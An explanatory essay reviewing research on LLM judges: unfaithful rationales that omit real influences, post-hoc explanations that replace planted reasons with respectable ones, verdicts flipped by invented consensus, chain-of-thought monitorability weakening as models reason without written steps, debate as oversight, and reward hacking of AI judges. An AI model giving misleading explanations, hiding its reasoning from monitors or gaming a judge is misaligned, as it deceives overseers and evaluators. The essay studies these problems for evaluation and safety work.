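In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions about two people from different social groups. They added a sentence of weak evidence about the people, then switched which person it described. The models' answers shifted with influences that their written reasoning did not mention. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues found that models sometimes ignore their written reasoning when they produce a final answer. Reasoning models, which generate long working before they reply, also leave out influences. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that these models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers (recounted in Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, *Faithful or Fabricated?*, 2026). Korbak, Balesni and colleagues nevertheless recommended reading models' working for signs of an intent to misbehave (*Chain of Thought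 Monitorability*, 2025). They called the method promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile.

### Changing the labels on identical texts

Tapwal and colleagues had LLM judges read a document and two summaries of it, choose the better summary or declare a tie, and explain the verdict in a few sentences. In most of the experiments, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was much better than the other. The researchers then added labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of summarising program. They compared the resulting verdicts with those given when there were no labels, when the labels were swapped, and when the summaries carried meaningless badges.

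They wanted to know whether the labels made any difference. If *X* is the text, *C* the labels, *r* the verdict and *e* the rationale, a judge that ignores labels satisfies two conditions:

Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*)

E[φ(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[φ(*e*) | *X*]

Here φ is any measurable property of the rationale, such as how often it praises fluency. Changing the labels should not change the probability of each verdict or, on average, the content of the reasons.

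The paper presents this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliable explanations. A judge that grades summaries by length would pass the test, because labels do not change length. A judge could also fail the test and still be faithful, if it wrote that it preferred a summary because of the label. So the test is good at detecting an irrelevant influence, but someone still has to read the rationales to see whether they mention it.

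The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When they saw swapped labels, gave a verdict and then learned the true labels, they changed between 76% and 85% of their verdicts. The results for labels shown from the start are harder to interpret. With the true labels, all of the net movement in verdicts went towards the summary that the label favoured. With the labels swapped, almost none did. If labels alone determined the verdicts, swapping them should have moved the verdicts equally in the other direction, since the two summaries were equivalent. The paper's main measure here is also the share of the movement that followed the label, not how many verdicts moved.

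A further experiment is more informative about the rationales. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text, which moved 4 to 11 percentage points of the verdicts towards it, depending on the judge. Between 30% and 55% of the rationales used language that fitted the padding, treating extra length as a sign of detail. A developer reading such a rationale would see an ordinary claim about content, with nothing to suggest that length had mattered.

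Asking for more reasoning did not help by itself. When the prompt told the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, padding shifted the verdicts by 9 to 14 points, and 48% to 70% of the rationales fitted it. A stricter procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with quotations from the texts, and then had to score the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes. Padding then shifted the verdicts by at most 2 points, and revealing the true labels reversed only 5% to 22% of them. Part of the gain came from the judges declaring far more ties, which was the right verdict for equivalent summaries.

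These figures come from one task, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It also reports that rationales changed a great deal even when the verdict stayed the same. But it scores that change at 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 would mean unrelated texts, which looks too high for two explanations of the same choice.

### Planting a thought and asking about it

A developer might ask the model afterwards why it gave its verdict, hoping to learn more. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such after-the-fact explanations in three open reasoning models, which were answering general questions rather than grading.

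The researchers chose 50 requests for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, giving a reason to leave that item out. Some reasons were hostile, such as that the model should avoid Einstein because it hates humans. Others were mild, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. After each list, they asked the model why the item was missing, and another model checked whether the reply gave the planted reason. The researchers collected 100 lists for each request, model and condition.

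| Model | Lists with the item, no planted thought | After a hostile thought | After a mild thought | Replies giving the hostile reason | Replies giving the mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted thoughts had a large effect on the lists, so these models' written reasoning does influence their answers. An evaluator who has access to a judge's reasoning should therefore keep it. The explanations the models gave afterwards were much less useful, because they typically replaced the planted reason with a respectable but unrelated one, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields.

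The low rates for hostile thoughts may be a poor guide to grading, because developers train models not to repeat such statements. The rates for mild thoughts are a better guide, but they vary widely and may be too low. The researchers appear to have asked the follow-up question for every list with a planted thought, including lists that still contained the item. If none of the replies for those lists gave the planted reason, DeepSeek-R1's rate for mild thoughts among the remaining lists would be about 63% instead of 35%.

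Even a model that always reported its working could omit a cause of its verdict. A preference for long answers, for example, may never appear in the working, so the model could not report it when later asked to explain. The researchers in this experiment knew the cause because they had put it there, but a developer who questions an LLM judge has no known cause to check the reply against.

### Ruling against evidence the judge had listed

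Some failures are visible in the judge's own text. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, studied LLM judges that check factual claims against supplied evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 96%, although the dataset's label was "conflicting".

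Xu then tested four newer judges on 150 claims with that label. The prompt explained at length when to use "conflicting" and gave three worked examples, yet the judges still returned a one-sided verdict on 21% to 48% of the claims. In another version, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave its verdict with that list available. The last column below shows how many of the resulting one-sided verdicts contradicted items on the judge's own list.

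| LLM judge | One-sided verdicts, standard prompt | One-sided verdicts after listing the evidence | Of these, verdicts against listed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 (70%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 (35%) |

In total, 81 of the 155 one-sided verdicts went against evidence the same model had just listed, typically two items. Listing the evidence reduced errors for three judges and slightly increased them for the fourth.

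The LLM judge's instructions reserved a separate verdict for mixed evidence. This distinguishes it from a court, which can list evidence on both sides and rule for one without anyone calling that unfaithful. Still, some of the listed items may have been too minor to count as a real conflict, and nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels. Xu tried to have people review them but did not complete the work.

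Xu also gave each judge the claim and evidence again in a new session, without its earlier verdict, and asked only whether the evidence contained material points on both sides. The judge had to quote a passage for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found a conflict in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had wrongly given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. When their one-sided verdicts had been correct, they reported a conflict only 8% and 12% of the time. The other two judges failed a validity check that Xu had set in advance, so their results are inconclusive. For the two that passed, a simple question often brought out a point that should have changed the verdict. This is roughly what a cross-examiner hopes for, but it does not establish that the model had registered the conflict when it produced the verdict.

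A developer can learn very little about close calls from a judge's next-token probabilities when the verdict follows the reasons. Xu measured the probability that gpt-oss-120b assigned to its verdict as it wrote it. Across 279 replies, the probability never fell below 99.99%, and "conflicting" was not among the 20 most likely options in any of the 57 mistaken one-sided verdicts. The prompt required reasons first, so the model had already stated its conclusion in prose before it reached the verdict.

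### True reasons that do not decide the case

One way to test a rationale is to change what it names and see whether the verdict changes. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* shows why this test can mislead. Its 20 models explained denials made by sets of written rules, such as those for food assistance and access to computer systems, rather than their own decisions, so the researchers could calculate the real reasons exactly. The study measures whether a true reason is useful and does not measure faithfulness.

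In one of its cases, a family applying for public housing has assets above the limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a denial. A model's explanation that the assets are too high is correct, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, the housing authority will deny it again because of the home.

When several sets of facts are each enough for a denial, changing the facts named in an explanation can reverse the denial only if the explanation names at least one changeable fact from each set. In the housing case, one set contains the assets and the other contains the home. The explanation names only the assets, so changing them cannot reverse the denial. In six of the seven rule systems, for at least 95% of the denials that had several reasons, changing the facts in any single true reason would not have reversed the denial. The strongest commercial models named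 enough facts to reverse the denial in 92% to 99% of such cases, while small open models did so in 23% to 70%.

An LLM judge may similarly fail an answer for three separate faults and mention only one. If the developer repairs that fault and the answer fails again, the fault it named may still have been a real reason for the first verdict. Evaluators can reduce this problem by asking for every fault. When the researchers added a sentence asking for every rule behind the denial, all 14 open models that had been below 90% improved, by 14 to 61 percentage points.

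The wording of the question also affected how well the LLM judges did. When asked whether an explanation's reasons were correct, the study's three judges were little better than chance (0.5) at picking out useful explanations. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 out of 1, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.67. A strong model can therefore do well on a question about a checkable outcome even when it does poorly on a general question about correctness.

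### Cross-examining an explanation

In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a program that questions a model about its explanation. The program breaks the original question and the explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It then finds statements that connect to one of the possible answers, turns them into yes-or-no questions, and works out which reply would be consistent with what the model already wrote. If the model gives the other reply, the program records an inconsistency.

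In the paper's example, one guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction while another hands out flyers, and the question is which guest is giving. The model's explanation describes the donor as giving items, but its final answer is the guest with the flyers. The program can then generate a follow-up question about whether donating items is giving. The model's answer should be no if it is consistent with choosing the other guest.

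The evaluation covered only 20 explanations, all from one older model, Flan-UL2. With the best version of the program, 45% of attempts produced a question that at least two of three human reviewers gave the top mark, and 30% produced no usable question. A language model that wrote the questions by itself got top marks on 38% of attempts. The reviewers marked the quality of the questions, so the study does not show how often such questioning exposes an unfaithful explanation.

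Villa and colleagues state that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness. The judge that failed a short answer for lacking a drowsiness warning could stay consistent through any number of questions. It would reply that the answer lacks the warning and that the rubric requires one. Both replies are true and agree with the rationale, but the answer's length produced the verdict. The format also favours consistency, because the evaluator usually feeds the earlier rationale back to the model along with the question, and the model generates a reply that fits both.

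Contradictions are more informative, but Villa and colleagues could not rule out that some came from chance variation in the model's replies. Before relying on a contradiction, a developer should repeat the question in several new sessions.

### Verdicts without visible reasoning

A model's written reasoning can help explain its verdict only if the model needed that reasoning to reach it, and models increasingly don't need it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reports the results of tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs on leading models before release. It finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. This is a practical concern because developers commonly use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning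 (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the institute's figures for mathematics. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

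The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that as models' initial training on text improves, they reason better without written steps. Later training can also make them better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI's researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

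None of these tests measured grading. But deciding whether a short answer mentions a pharmacist is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a strong model could probably reach many verdicts before writing its rationale. Putting the reasons first does not ensure that they influence the verdict.

Training may reverse part of this loss. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. The method improved monitoring of three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, and also of models that had not been degraded. But an LLM judge's reasoning could be informative and still be unfaithful. If a judge graded by length but wrote "lacks depth" before every fail, a reader could predict its verdicts from its reasoning without learning that they depended on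 length.

### The comparison with human reasons

People who defend questioning an LLM judge can reply that human witnesses and courts rationalise too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, but none gave its position as a reason. An LLM judge does much the same when it prefers whichever answer comes first and then gives that answer's clarity as its reason. Courts have never refused to hear witnesses on the ground that people misreport their own reasons, and they do not require a trial judge's written reasons to be a record of her thoughts.

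A lawyer can also make use of a false reason. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors at a Texas murder trial had removed 10 of the 11 eligible Black members of the jury pool and gave reasons that had nothing to do with race. The U.S. Supreme Court found that some of those reasons applied just as well to white people whom the prosecutors had accepted, and it concluded, without a confession from the prosecutors, that the reasons were a pretext. A developer could check an LLM judge's stated reason against its other verdicts in the same way. If the judge failed one model's answer for citing no sources but passed 40 answers from other models that also cited none, the missing sources are unlikely to be the full explanation.

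This is a good reason not to ignore rationales altogether, but the comparison with people has limits. When a prosecutor gives a false reason, the most likely explanation is often that he is hiding the true one. An LLM judge that gives a false reason may have written a poor rationale for a sound verdict, as judges sometimes did in tests by Li and colleagues. A false rationale is therefore weaker evidence of bias in a model than a false reason is in a person.

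Human witnesses can also reveal facts that only they know, as Sylvia Crawford could by saying that she had shut her eyes during the stabbing. An LLM judge has no such private knowledge. Questioning it may draw attention to a passage everyone had overlooked, as happened with the conflicting evidence in Xu's study, but cannot reveal a fact about the answer that a careful reader could not find.

### What a rationale can be used for

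A false claim in a rationale is grounds for grading the answer again. It does not justify an automatic pass, because the verdict may be right for another reason.

Evaluators can check rationales for contradictions before publishing. In Xu's experiment, a simple script could have flagged every verdict that went against evidence the judge itself had listed, even if no one knew the cause. The script would have missed cases where the judge never listed the opposing evidence, so unflagged verdicts could still conflict with the evidence.

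A rationale can also suggest what to test. If it lists a missing warning as a fault, the developer can add the warning and run the judge again, though other faults in the answer may also affect the verdict. If several rationales list detail as a strength of long answers, the developer can pad a short one and see whether the verdict changes.

All of this depends on the evaluator keeping the rationale that the judge wrote when it gave its verdict. An explanation requested later is new text, and if the verdict has changed, the model may justify the opposite result just as fluently. Evaluators should not offer rationales as proof that a judge is fair. If a developer complains that a judge favours long answers, the evaluator cannot rebut the complaint by pointing out that the rationales never mention length.

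## Whether arguing with an LLM judge corrects its mistakes

A developer who finds a false claim in an LLM judge's rationale will want to point it out and ask for a new verdict. If the verdict changes, the objection may have corrected a mistake, but the judge may also change its verdict after any confident objection.

Arguing with an LLM judge improves its verdicts only if the wrong ones are much more likely to change than the right ones. Researchers test this by collecting verdicts on items with known answers, objecting to the verdicts and recording which ones change. A change of verdict, or flip, is corrective if it moves towards the reference label (the answer that counts as correct) and corrupting if it moves away.

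### Nine judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, put nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI through the same series of challenges. Across 14 tasks, the models judged whether replies were safe, whether texts were toxic, whether a person or a program had written a passage, and how far replies to political questions hedged or refused. Each kind of judgement came in a two-way and a five-point version.

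The researchers first made changes that should not matter, such as adding a string of random characters to the prompt. These altered between 2% and 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. They then objected to every verdict for up to ten turns. Some objections only expressed doubt. Others gave a counterargument, attributed an argument to an experienced expert, or falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge. In the hardest test, another model read the conversation so far and tailored each new objection to it. On the five-point scale, a verdict counts as flipped if it moves by at least two points.

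| Kind of objection | Two-way verdicts flipped after 1 turn | After 10 turns | Five-point scores flipped after 1 turn | After 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| Invented consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Mixture of the above | 21.7% | 37.1% | 8.5% | 23.7% |
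| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

The paper's summary gives higher figures, with judges changing 25–71% of verdicts under scripted objections and 62–91% against an adaptive persuader. Both ranges seem to describe differences between tasks, not between models. Averaged over the nine judges, the invented consensus flipped 25% of two-way toxicity verdicts and 71% of two-way verdicts on who had written a text. A counterargument flipped only 2% or 3% of five-point safety scores. In the 62–91% range, an item counts as flipped if any of three persuaders succeeded. The table's figures appear to average over the persuaders, so they are a better guide to what one determined opponent could achieve.

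The content of the objection often made little difference. After ten turns, repeatedly expressing doubt had flipped slightly more two-way verdicts than repeating a counterargument. The invented consensus was much more effective than either, but it included three arguments instead of one, so the false claim of agreement may not explain the whole gap.

Averaged over all the objections and tasks, GPT-5 kept 42% of its verdicts, the ordinary version of Grok 4.1 kept 65%, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 kept 81%. The three judges that kept the most verdicts were also the only three run with reasoning switched on, so reasoning may help, although the study did not set out to test it. A judge's consistency under trivial changes was a poor predictor of whether it would keep its verdicts when challenged. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was the least consistent of the nine judges under trivial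 changes, and Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistent, changed 44% of its verdicts under sustained pressure.

The researchers chose borderline items for most of the tasks, which raised the flip rates. In one safety dataset, scripted objections flipped 12–20% of two-way verdicts on an ordinary sample, compared with 18–29% on borderline items. The adaptive persuaders flipped about 70% in both groups. Judges also changed their verdicts more often on items that had divided human annotators. The invented consensus flipped 37% of those, compared with 27% of the items on which annotators had agreed, so some of the flipping probably reflects real uncertainty about the answer.

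Even the lower rates would matter to a published score. In the earlier example, a model passed 410 of 500 items. If its developer argued against all 90 fails and 15% of them flipped, the score would rise from 82% to nearly 85%, whether or not the original grades were mistakes.

### What random flipping would produce

*Jagged Judges* describes successful pressure on LLM judges as almost always "net-corrupting". On the datasets with reference labels, 56–63% of flips under scripted objections were corrupting (from a correct verdict to an incorrect one), as were 70% of flips under the adaptive persuader. The paper infers that the judges' tendency to agree with a challenger outweighs accurate reassessment.

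These shares are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the judges were before anyone objected. Take a judge that is right on a share *a* of *n* two-way items, and suppose it flips a fraction *f* of its verdicts at random. It flips *afn* right verdicts and (1 − *a*)*fn* wrong ones. With only two options, flipping a right verdict always makes it wrong, and flipping a wrong one always makes it right. The corrupting share of flips is then

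*afn* / (*afn* + (1 − *a*)*fn*) = *a*

A judge that starts out right on 60% of items will therefore produce about 60% corrupting flips by chance alone. To find out whether pressure does worse than chance, one has to compare how often right and wrong verdicts flip. If *s* is the corrupting share,

(flip rate of right verdicts) / (flip rate of wrong verdicts) = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *a*) / *a*]

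A ratio above 1 means that right verdicts gave way more readily than wrong ones.

| Judge's accuracy before any objection | Ratio if 60% of flips are corrupting | Ratio if 70% are corrupting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.33 |
| 60% | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 70% | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.38 | 0.58 |

*Jagged Judges* appears to compare the corrective share with 50%, which is the right baseline only if the judges were right half the time before the pressure began. It does not account for their actual initial accuracy. If that was above 63%, the scripted objections overturned wrong verdicts at a higher rate than right ones. Accuracy near 60% is also plausible because the items were difficult, and the flips would then look random. The adaptive persuader did worse than chance only if initial accuracy was below 70%.

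The same caution applies to the paper's finding that flips tended towards the stricter verdict on two-way scales and the more lenient one on five-point scales. The direction of the flips depends partly on how many verdicts were strict to begin with.

Random flips still lower a judge's accuracy, from *a* to *a* − *f*(2*a* − 1), where *f* is the share of verdicts flipped. A judge that is right on 80% of items and flips a quarter of its verdicts at random falls to 65%. An evaluator therefore has good reason not to let a judge revise its verdicts under such pressure. But the share of flips that turn correct verdicts into wrong ones does not by itself prove that argument is more likely to overturn a correct verdict than a wrong one.

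In the experiment, the researchers argued against every verdict, right or wrong, so the judge could not infer from an objection alone that a verdict was more likely to be wrong. An honest developer would object mainly to verdicts it believed were mistaken.

### Challenges that name either answer

The missing accuracy figure is available for a smaller study, *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026). Two older judges, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, each chose the better answer in 100 pairs from public benchmarks. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the answer that the judge had rejected flipped 49% of verdicts, and challenges that cited experts flipped 74%.

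People had recorded their own preferences for 86 of the pairs, and 68% of the judges' original verdicts matched them. The challenges overturned 45% of the right verdicts and 54% of the wrong ones, so 64% of the flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one. Random flipping would have made that share about 68%. The judges were therefore slightly better than chance at telling their mistakes from their correct verdicts, but at those rates their agreement with people still falls from 68% to about 55%.

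Dutta and Moharir then ran a counterbalanced test. In the first test, the challenge always recommended the answer the judge had rejected, so any flip looked like obedience to the challenger. In the second, they chose which answer to recommend without regard to the verdict, so about half of the challenges supported the judge's original answer. This time 19.4% of verdicts flipped. The judges' final verdicts matched the recommended answer 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after a neutral request to reconsider, so the challenges had not steered the judges towards it.

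Together, these two results show that a challenge can easily change a judge's verdict without steering the judge toward the answer it argues for. The percentages imply that the judges abandoned about 18% of the verdicts that the challenge opposed and 21% of those it supported. A developer would gain little from such a judge if the evaluator reopened wins and losses alike. But a developer who contests only its losses gains from every changed verdict, because the only other possible verdict is a win.

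The two tests are hard to reconcile. When opposed, judges reversed 49% of their verdicts in the first test and apparently only 18% in the second. If the higher rate had held in the second test, the counterbalanced challenges would have moved the judges towards the recommended answer by about 24 percentage points. Wording may explain part of the gap, since a challenge that reports experts' disagreement and then recommends the answer the judge already chose is confusing. Six of eight entries changed places in the ranking in the first test, while the pooled ranking of the six named systems did not change in the second.

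The effect also depended on when the argument stopped. In a sequence of three challenges, 10% of verdicts differed from the original after the first (an expression of doubt), 39% after the second (an appeal to authority) and 19% after the third (an argument from evidence). A developer who could end the conversation at any point would change the most verdicts by stopping after the second challenge.

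### The same argument as a reply and side by side

How the argument is presented to the model also matters. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) gave eight models multiple-choice questions and collected cases in which two models disagreed. They balanced the cases so that each model had originally answered correctly about half the time. They then gave each model the other's reasoning, either as a user's reply to its own answer or in a new prompt that showed both answers together and asked which was more accurate.

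| Model | Right answers given up: reply | Right answers given up: side by side | Wrong answers given up: reply | Wrong answers given up: side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Average of all eight | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

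Seven of the eight models changed their answers more often in response to the reply than in the side-by-side format, though for DeepSeek-V3 the difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini did the opposite. On average, the side-by-side format kept models from abandoning 14 of every 100 right answers, but also from correcting about 11 of every 100 wrong ones. The most persuasive reply in the study only stated what the answer should be, without giving reasons. It changed 84.5% of answers, including three quarters of the right ones.

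These models were answering questions, not grading, but their rates suggest when an evaluator should reopen a verdict. Suppose a model starts with accuracy *a* and, after hearing the rival argument, gives up a share *c* of its right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones. Hearing the argument on every item improves accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*w* > *ac*, or *a* < *w*/(*w* + *c*). With the averages above, that limit is about 60% for a reply and 64% for a side-by-side comparison. A judge that was right on 80% of items would lose about 23 percentage points of accuracy in the first format and 14 in the second.

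Losses in practice would probably be smaller, because the study used only questions on which models disagreed, and verdicts on easier questions should be harder to overturn. Showing both sides reduces the losses but does not eliminate them. Evaluators should reopen a verdict only when someone gives a specific reason to doubt it, so that a large share of the verdicts they reopen were wrong to begin with.

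### When a judge resists a correct objection

LLM judges can also keep their verdicts when they should change them. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested 13 models that classified requests as safe or unsafe under a written definition, then changed the definition. One version made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even a request for self-harm resources. On a multilingual set of prompts, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%.

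The judges were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one, which suggests that they had been applying a boundary learned in training. When the researchers dropped the word "safety" and asked the judges to sort the same items into class 1 or class 2, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new definitions, so they could evidently follow much more of the definition than they had before.

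*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports a different result for judges that review the recorded actions of AI agents. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one flipped 32–71% of verdicts, almost always in the intended direction. Both findings can be true, because relaxing a policy may conflict less with a judge's training than declaring all talk of self-harm safe. But meaningless changes to a policy's structure affected those judges about as much, so a large response to a new rule does not prove that a judge is responding to the rule's meaning.

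Giving judges new facts worked better than giving them new definitions. Alloula and colleagues wrote English prompts around slang and events too recent to be in most of the models' training data. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised the judges' average score by about 10%, and irrelevant explanations did little harm. A developer whose model used a new word correctly therefore has a fair chance of correcting the judge by explaining the word. A developer who rightly points out that the rubric permits a sensitive topic may fail, even if the same judge would have changed its verdict in response to three made-up reviewers.

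### Putting both sides to a fresh judge

An evaluator that accepts challenges should put them to the judge in a new session rather than forward them as replies. The prompt should present the case for the original verdict alongside the developer's case and ask for a verdict under the rubric, without revealing which side won the first time. The evaluator should also run the comparison in both orders, although in *Jagged Judges* reversing the order of two opposing arguments changed only 2–6% of verdicts, depending on the model.

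Claims about who agrees with the developer should be removed before the judge reads the case, since the judge cannot check them, but reasons should stay. Kim and Khashabi had another model score the reasoning in 319 disagreements from their study. Replies that succeeded tended to have slightly better reasoning than the answers they replaced, while replies that failed tended to have clearly worse reasoning than the original answers. If the rubric departs from common ideas of safety, neutral labels such as class 1 and class 2 may help the judge apply it.

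Somebody has to write the case for the original verdict, or the new judge receives only the developer's arguments. The original judge's rationale is the obvious starting point, but it may leave out what produced the verdict. A second model or a member of the evaluator's staff who has read the answer and the rubric might write a better defence.

### Debate before a judge

AI safety researchers have studied a similar arrangement since 2018, when Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. A developer arguing alone with an LLM judge is in much the same position as the consultant.

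Earlier experiments with human and LLM judges generally favour debate over consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in these experiments were less accurate under consultancy when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. With human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate beat consultancy for all five kinds of judge tested, and two ordinary LLM judges reached about 70% accuracy.

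The latest results are less encouraging for automated judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of little-known scientific and technical questions. Human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate. Those who dealt with a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

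Among the LLM judges, debate raised GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% under debate, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and from 84.4% to 76.6% under consultancy, which was significant. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

The paper's title overstates the contrast. The researchers had arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so the humans had plenty of room to improve. Even after the debate, they were right less often than any of the commercial models. GPT-5.2 did correct itself, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4 show that an evaluator cannot assume that hearing both sides will help a judge. The evaluator has to test the procedure on its own judge, using items whose answers it knows.

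*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a way to predict when debate will help a judge. One model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over hearing only the proposer in three of five pairings, and made no difference in the other two.

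In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critique to read. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, 67–82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed involved independent checking, compared with 16–31% when it had a critic.

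Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Letting the two sides answer each other left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the successful pairings. An evaluator could accept one written objection and one written defence, and skip the exchange of replies, where a persistent developer has most to gain. The result may not fully apply to a developer contesting a bad grade, because the critic was free to agree with the proposer and such a developer is not neutral.

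Letting several LLM judges discuss a disputed verdict can make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues tested panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus. Judges in the minority changed sides 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Larger panels of different models gained from discussion, but an evaluator that uses copies of one model should collect their votes separately.

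A discussion between judges also needs a full record. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) paired judges for up to three rounds of rebuttal, and pairing a very small model with a much stronger one raised measured accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points. However, the researchers had not kept the raw replies, and when their program could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded answer A by default. Some of the apparent persuasion may therefore have been a recording error, and the researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

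Training models through debate may also make them less likely to exploit a judge by earning high marks without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with standard training on an AI judge's feedback. They also cite work in which models trained through debate still learned to exploit the judge.

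### Witnesses who give up correct answers

*Jagged Judges* has no human comparison, so we can't conclude from its flip rates that models yield to pressure more than people do. A lawyer who disputes everything a witness says may talk her out of true answers as well as false ones, even though the American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth".

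Suppose a child visits a police station and later answers ten yes-or-no questions about it, eight of them correctly. Months afterwards, a defence lawyer disputes all ten answers, and the child changes half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones. This is the random flipping described above, and it has the same effect, leaving the child with five correct answers instead of eight.

People do not always benefit from one-sided argument either. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, participants who dealt only with a consultant were no more accurate afterwards. They were judging claims about science and technology, not recalling something they had seen, so the result is weak evidence about witnesses. But it is a reason not to assume that people handle pressure better than models do.

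Dutta and Moharir suggest requiring an LLM judge to identify a substantive error before it changes a preference. An evaluator who adopted this rule would have to check that the judge still corrected real mistakes, because a judge that never changed its preferences would pass any test of whether it resists pressure.

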